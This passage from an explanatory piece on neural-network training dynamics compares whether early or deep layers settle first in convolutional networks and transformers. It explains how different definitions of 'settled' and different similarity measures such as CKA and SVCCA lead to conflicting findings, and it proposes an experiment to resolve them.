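In the first layer, a clear loop emerged around iteration 300, and the entropy stayed low from about iteration 500, roughly the end of the first epoch. The second layer instead began with a few dominant loops and developed many comparable ones, reaching this state only after about iteration 3,000. So on MNIST the first layer reached its lasting pattern earlier, which fits the bottom-up account. But the first layer was still changing around iteration 6,000, when a second loop appeared and accuracy was already 99%.

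The results from 60 networks trained on CIFAR-10 don't fit that account. The second layer reached a state with a few dominant loops at about iteration 1,200, then partly lost it after about iteration 5,700. The first layer didn't reach such a state until about iteration 11,100.

The times are not exactly comparable between layers or datasets, because the researchers used different settings to select the filters, different limits for what counted as a few dominant loops, and different optimisers to train the two sets of networks. They also pooled the networks, so the times show when a pattern appears in the whole collection, not in each network. A circle can also remain while individual filters move around it.

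### Why the answers differ

Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "settled". Raghu and colleagues ask how close a layer is to its final form, while Järve and colleagues ask whether a feature stays in the same layer for as long as it exists. By the second definition, a deep layer could replace all its features every 20 epochs and still count as stable, provided that none of them moved to another layer, while an early layer that kept the same features throughout training could count as unstable if those features also appeared and disappeared in neighbouring layers.

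Järve and colleagues' results suggest that this distinction matters. Features from some early layers lasted a long time even though they were not stable in position. Features that appeared in the middle and deep layers early in training tended to be short-lived. The transformer therefore looks more like the convolutional networks when compared by lifetime than by position.

What each method measures also matters. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the image that most strongly activated each unit, whereas SVCCA can give a perfect score even if every unit changes. Matching features can reveal a change despite a high CKA score, but the result depends on which features the autoencoders find. The loops describe a population of filters and don't show what any individual filter responds to.

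There may still be a real difference between the architectures. A convolutional network has to build large patterns from small ones, so its upper layers depend on what the lower ones detect. A transformer can combine distant patches from the start, and its residual connections carry information past each layer. Residual connections alone are unlikely to reverse the bottom-up order, because Raghu and colleagues found that order in ResNets, which also have them.

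Yuval Sharon and Yehuda Dar analysed both kinds of network in 2024. According to Järve and colleagues, Sharon and Dar found that deeper layers may change more during prolonged training, which is closer to the bottom-up account. Järve and colleagues saw more instability in the early layers, but they trained their networks for less time, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

The missing experiment would apply one measure to a convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same images, from the first iterations onwards. Each model would need several random seeds and the same learning rate in all its layers. Researchers would have to examine the transformer's patch vectors as well as its CLS token. Comparing each layer only with its own final version would avoid direct CKA comparisons between layers of different types.

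They would also need a definition of "settled" that accounts for where each layer starts. For example, a layer could count as settled once it has covered 90% of the distance from its initial similarity to a perfect score. A layer that starts at 0.8 would then have to reach 0.98, and one that starts at 0.1 would have to reach 0.91. A fixed cut-off of 0.75 would count the first layer as settled before training began.
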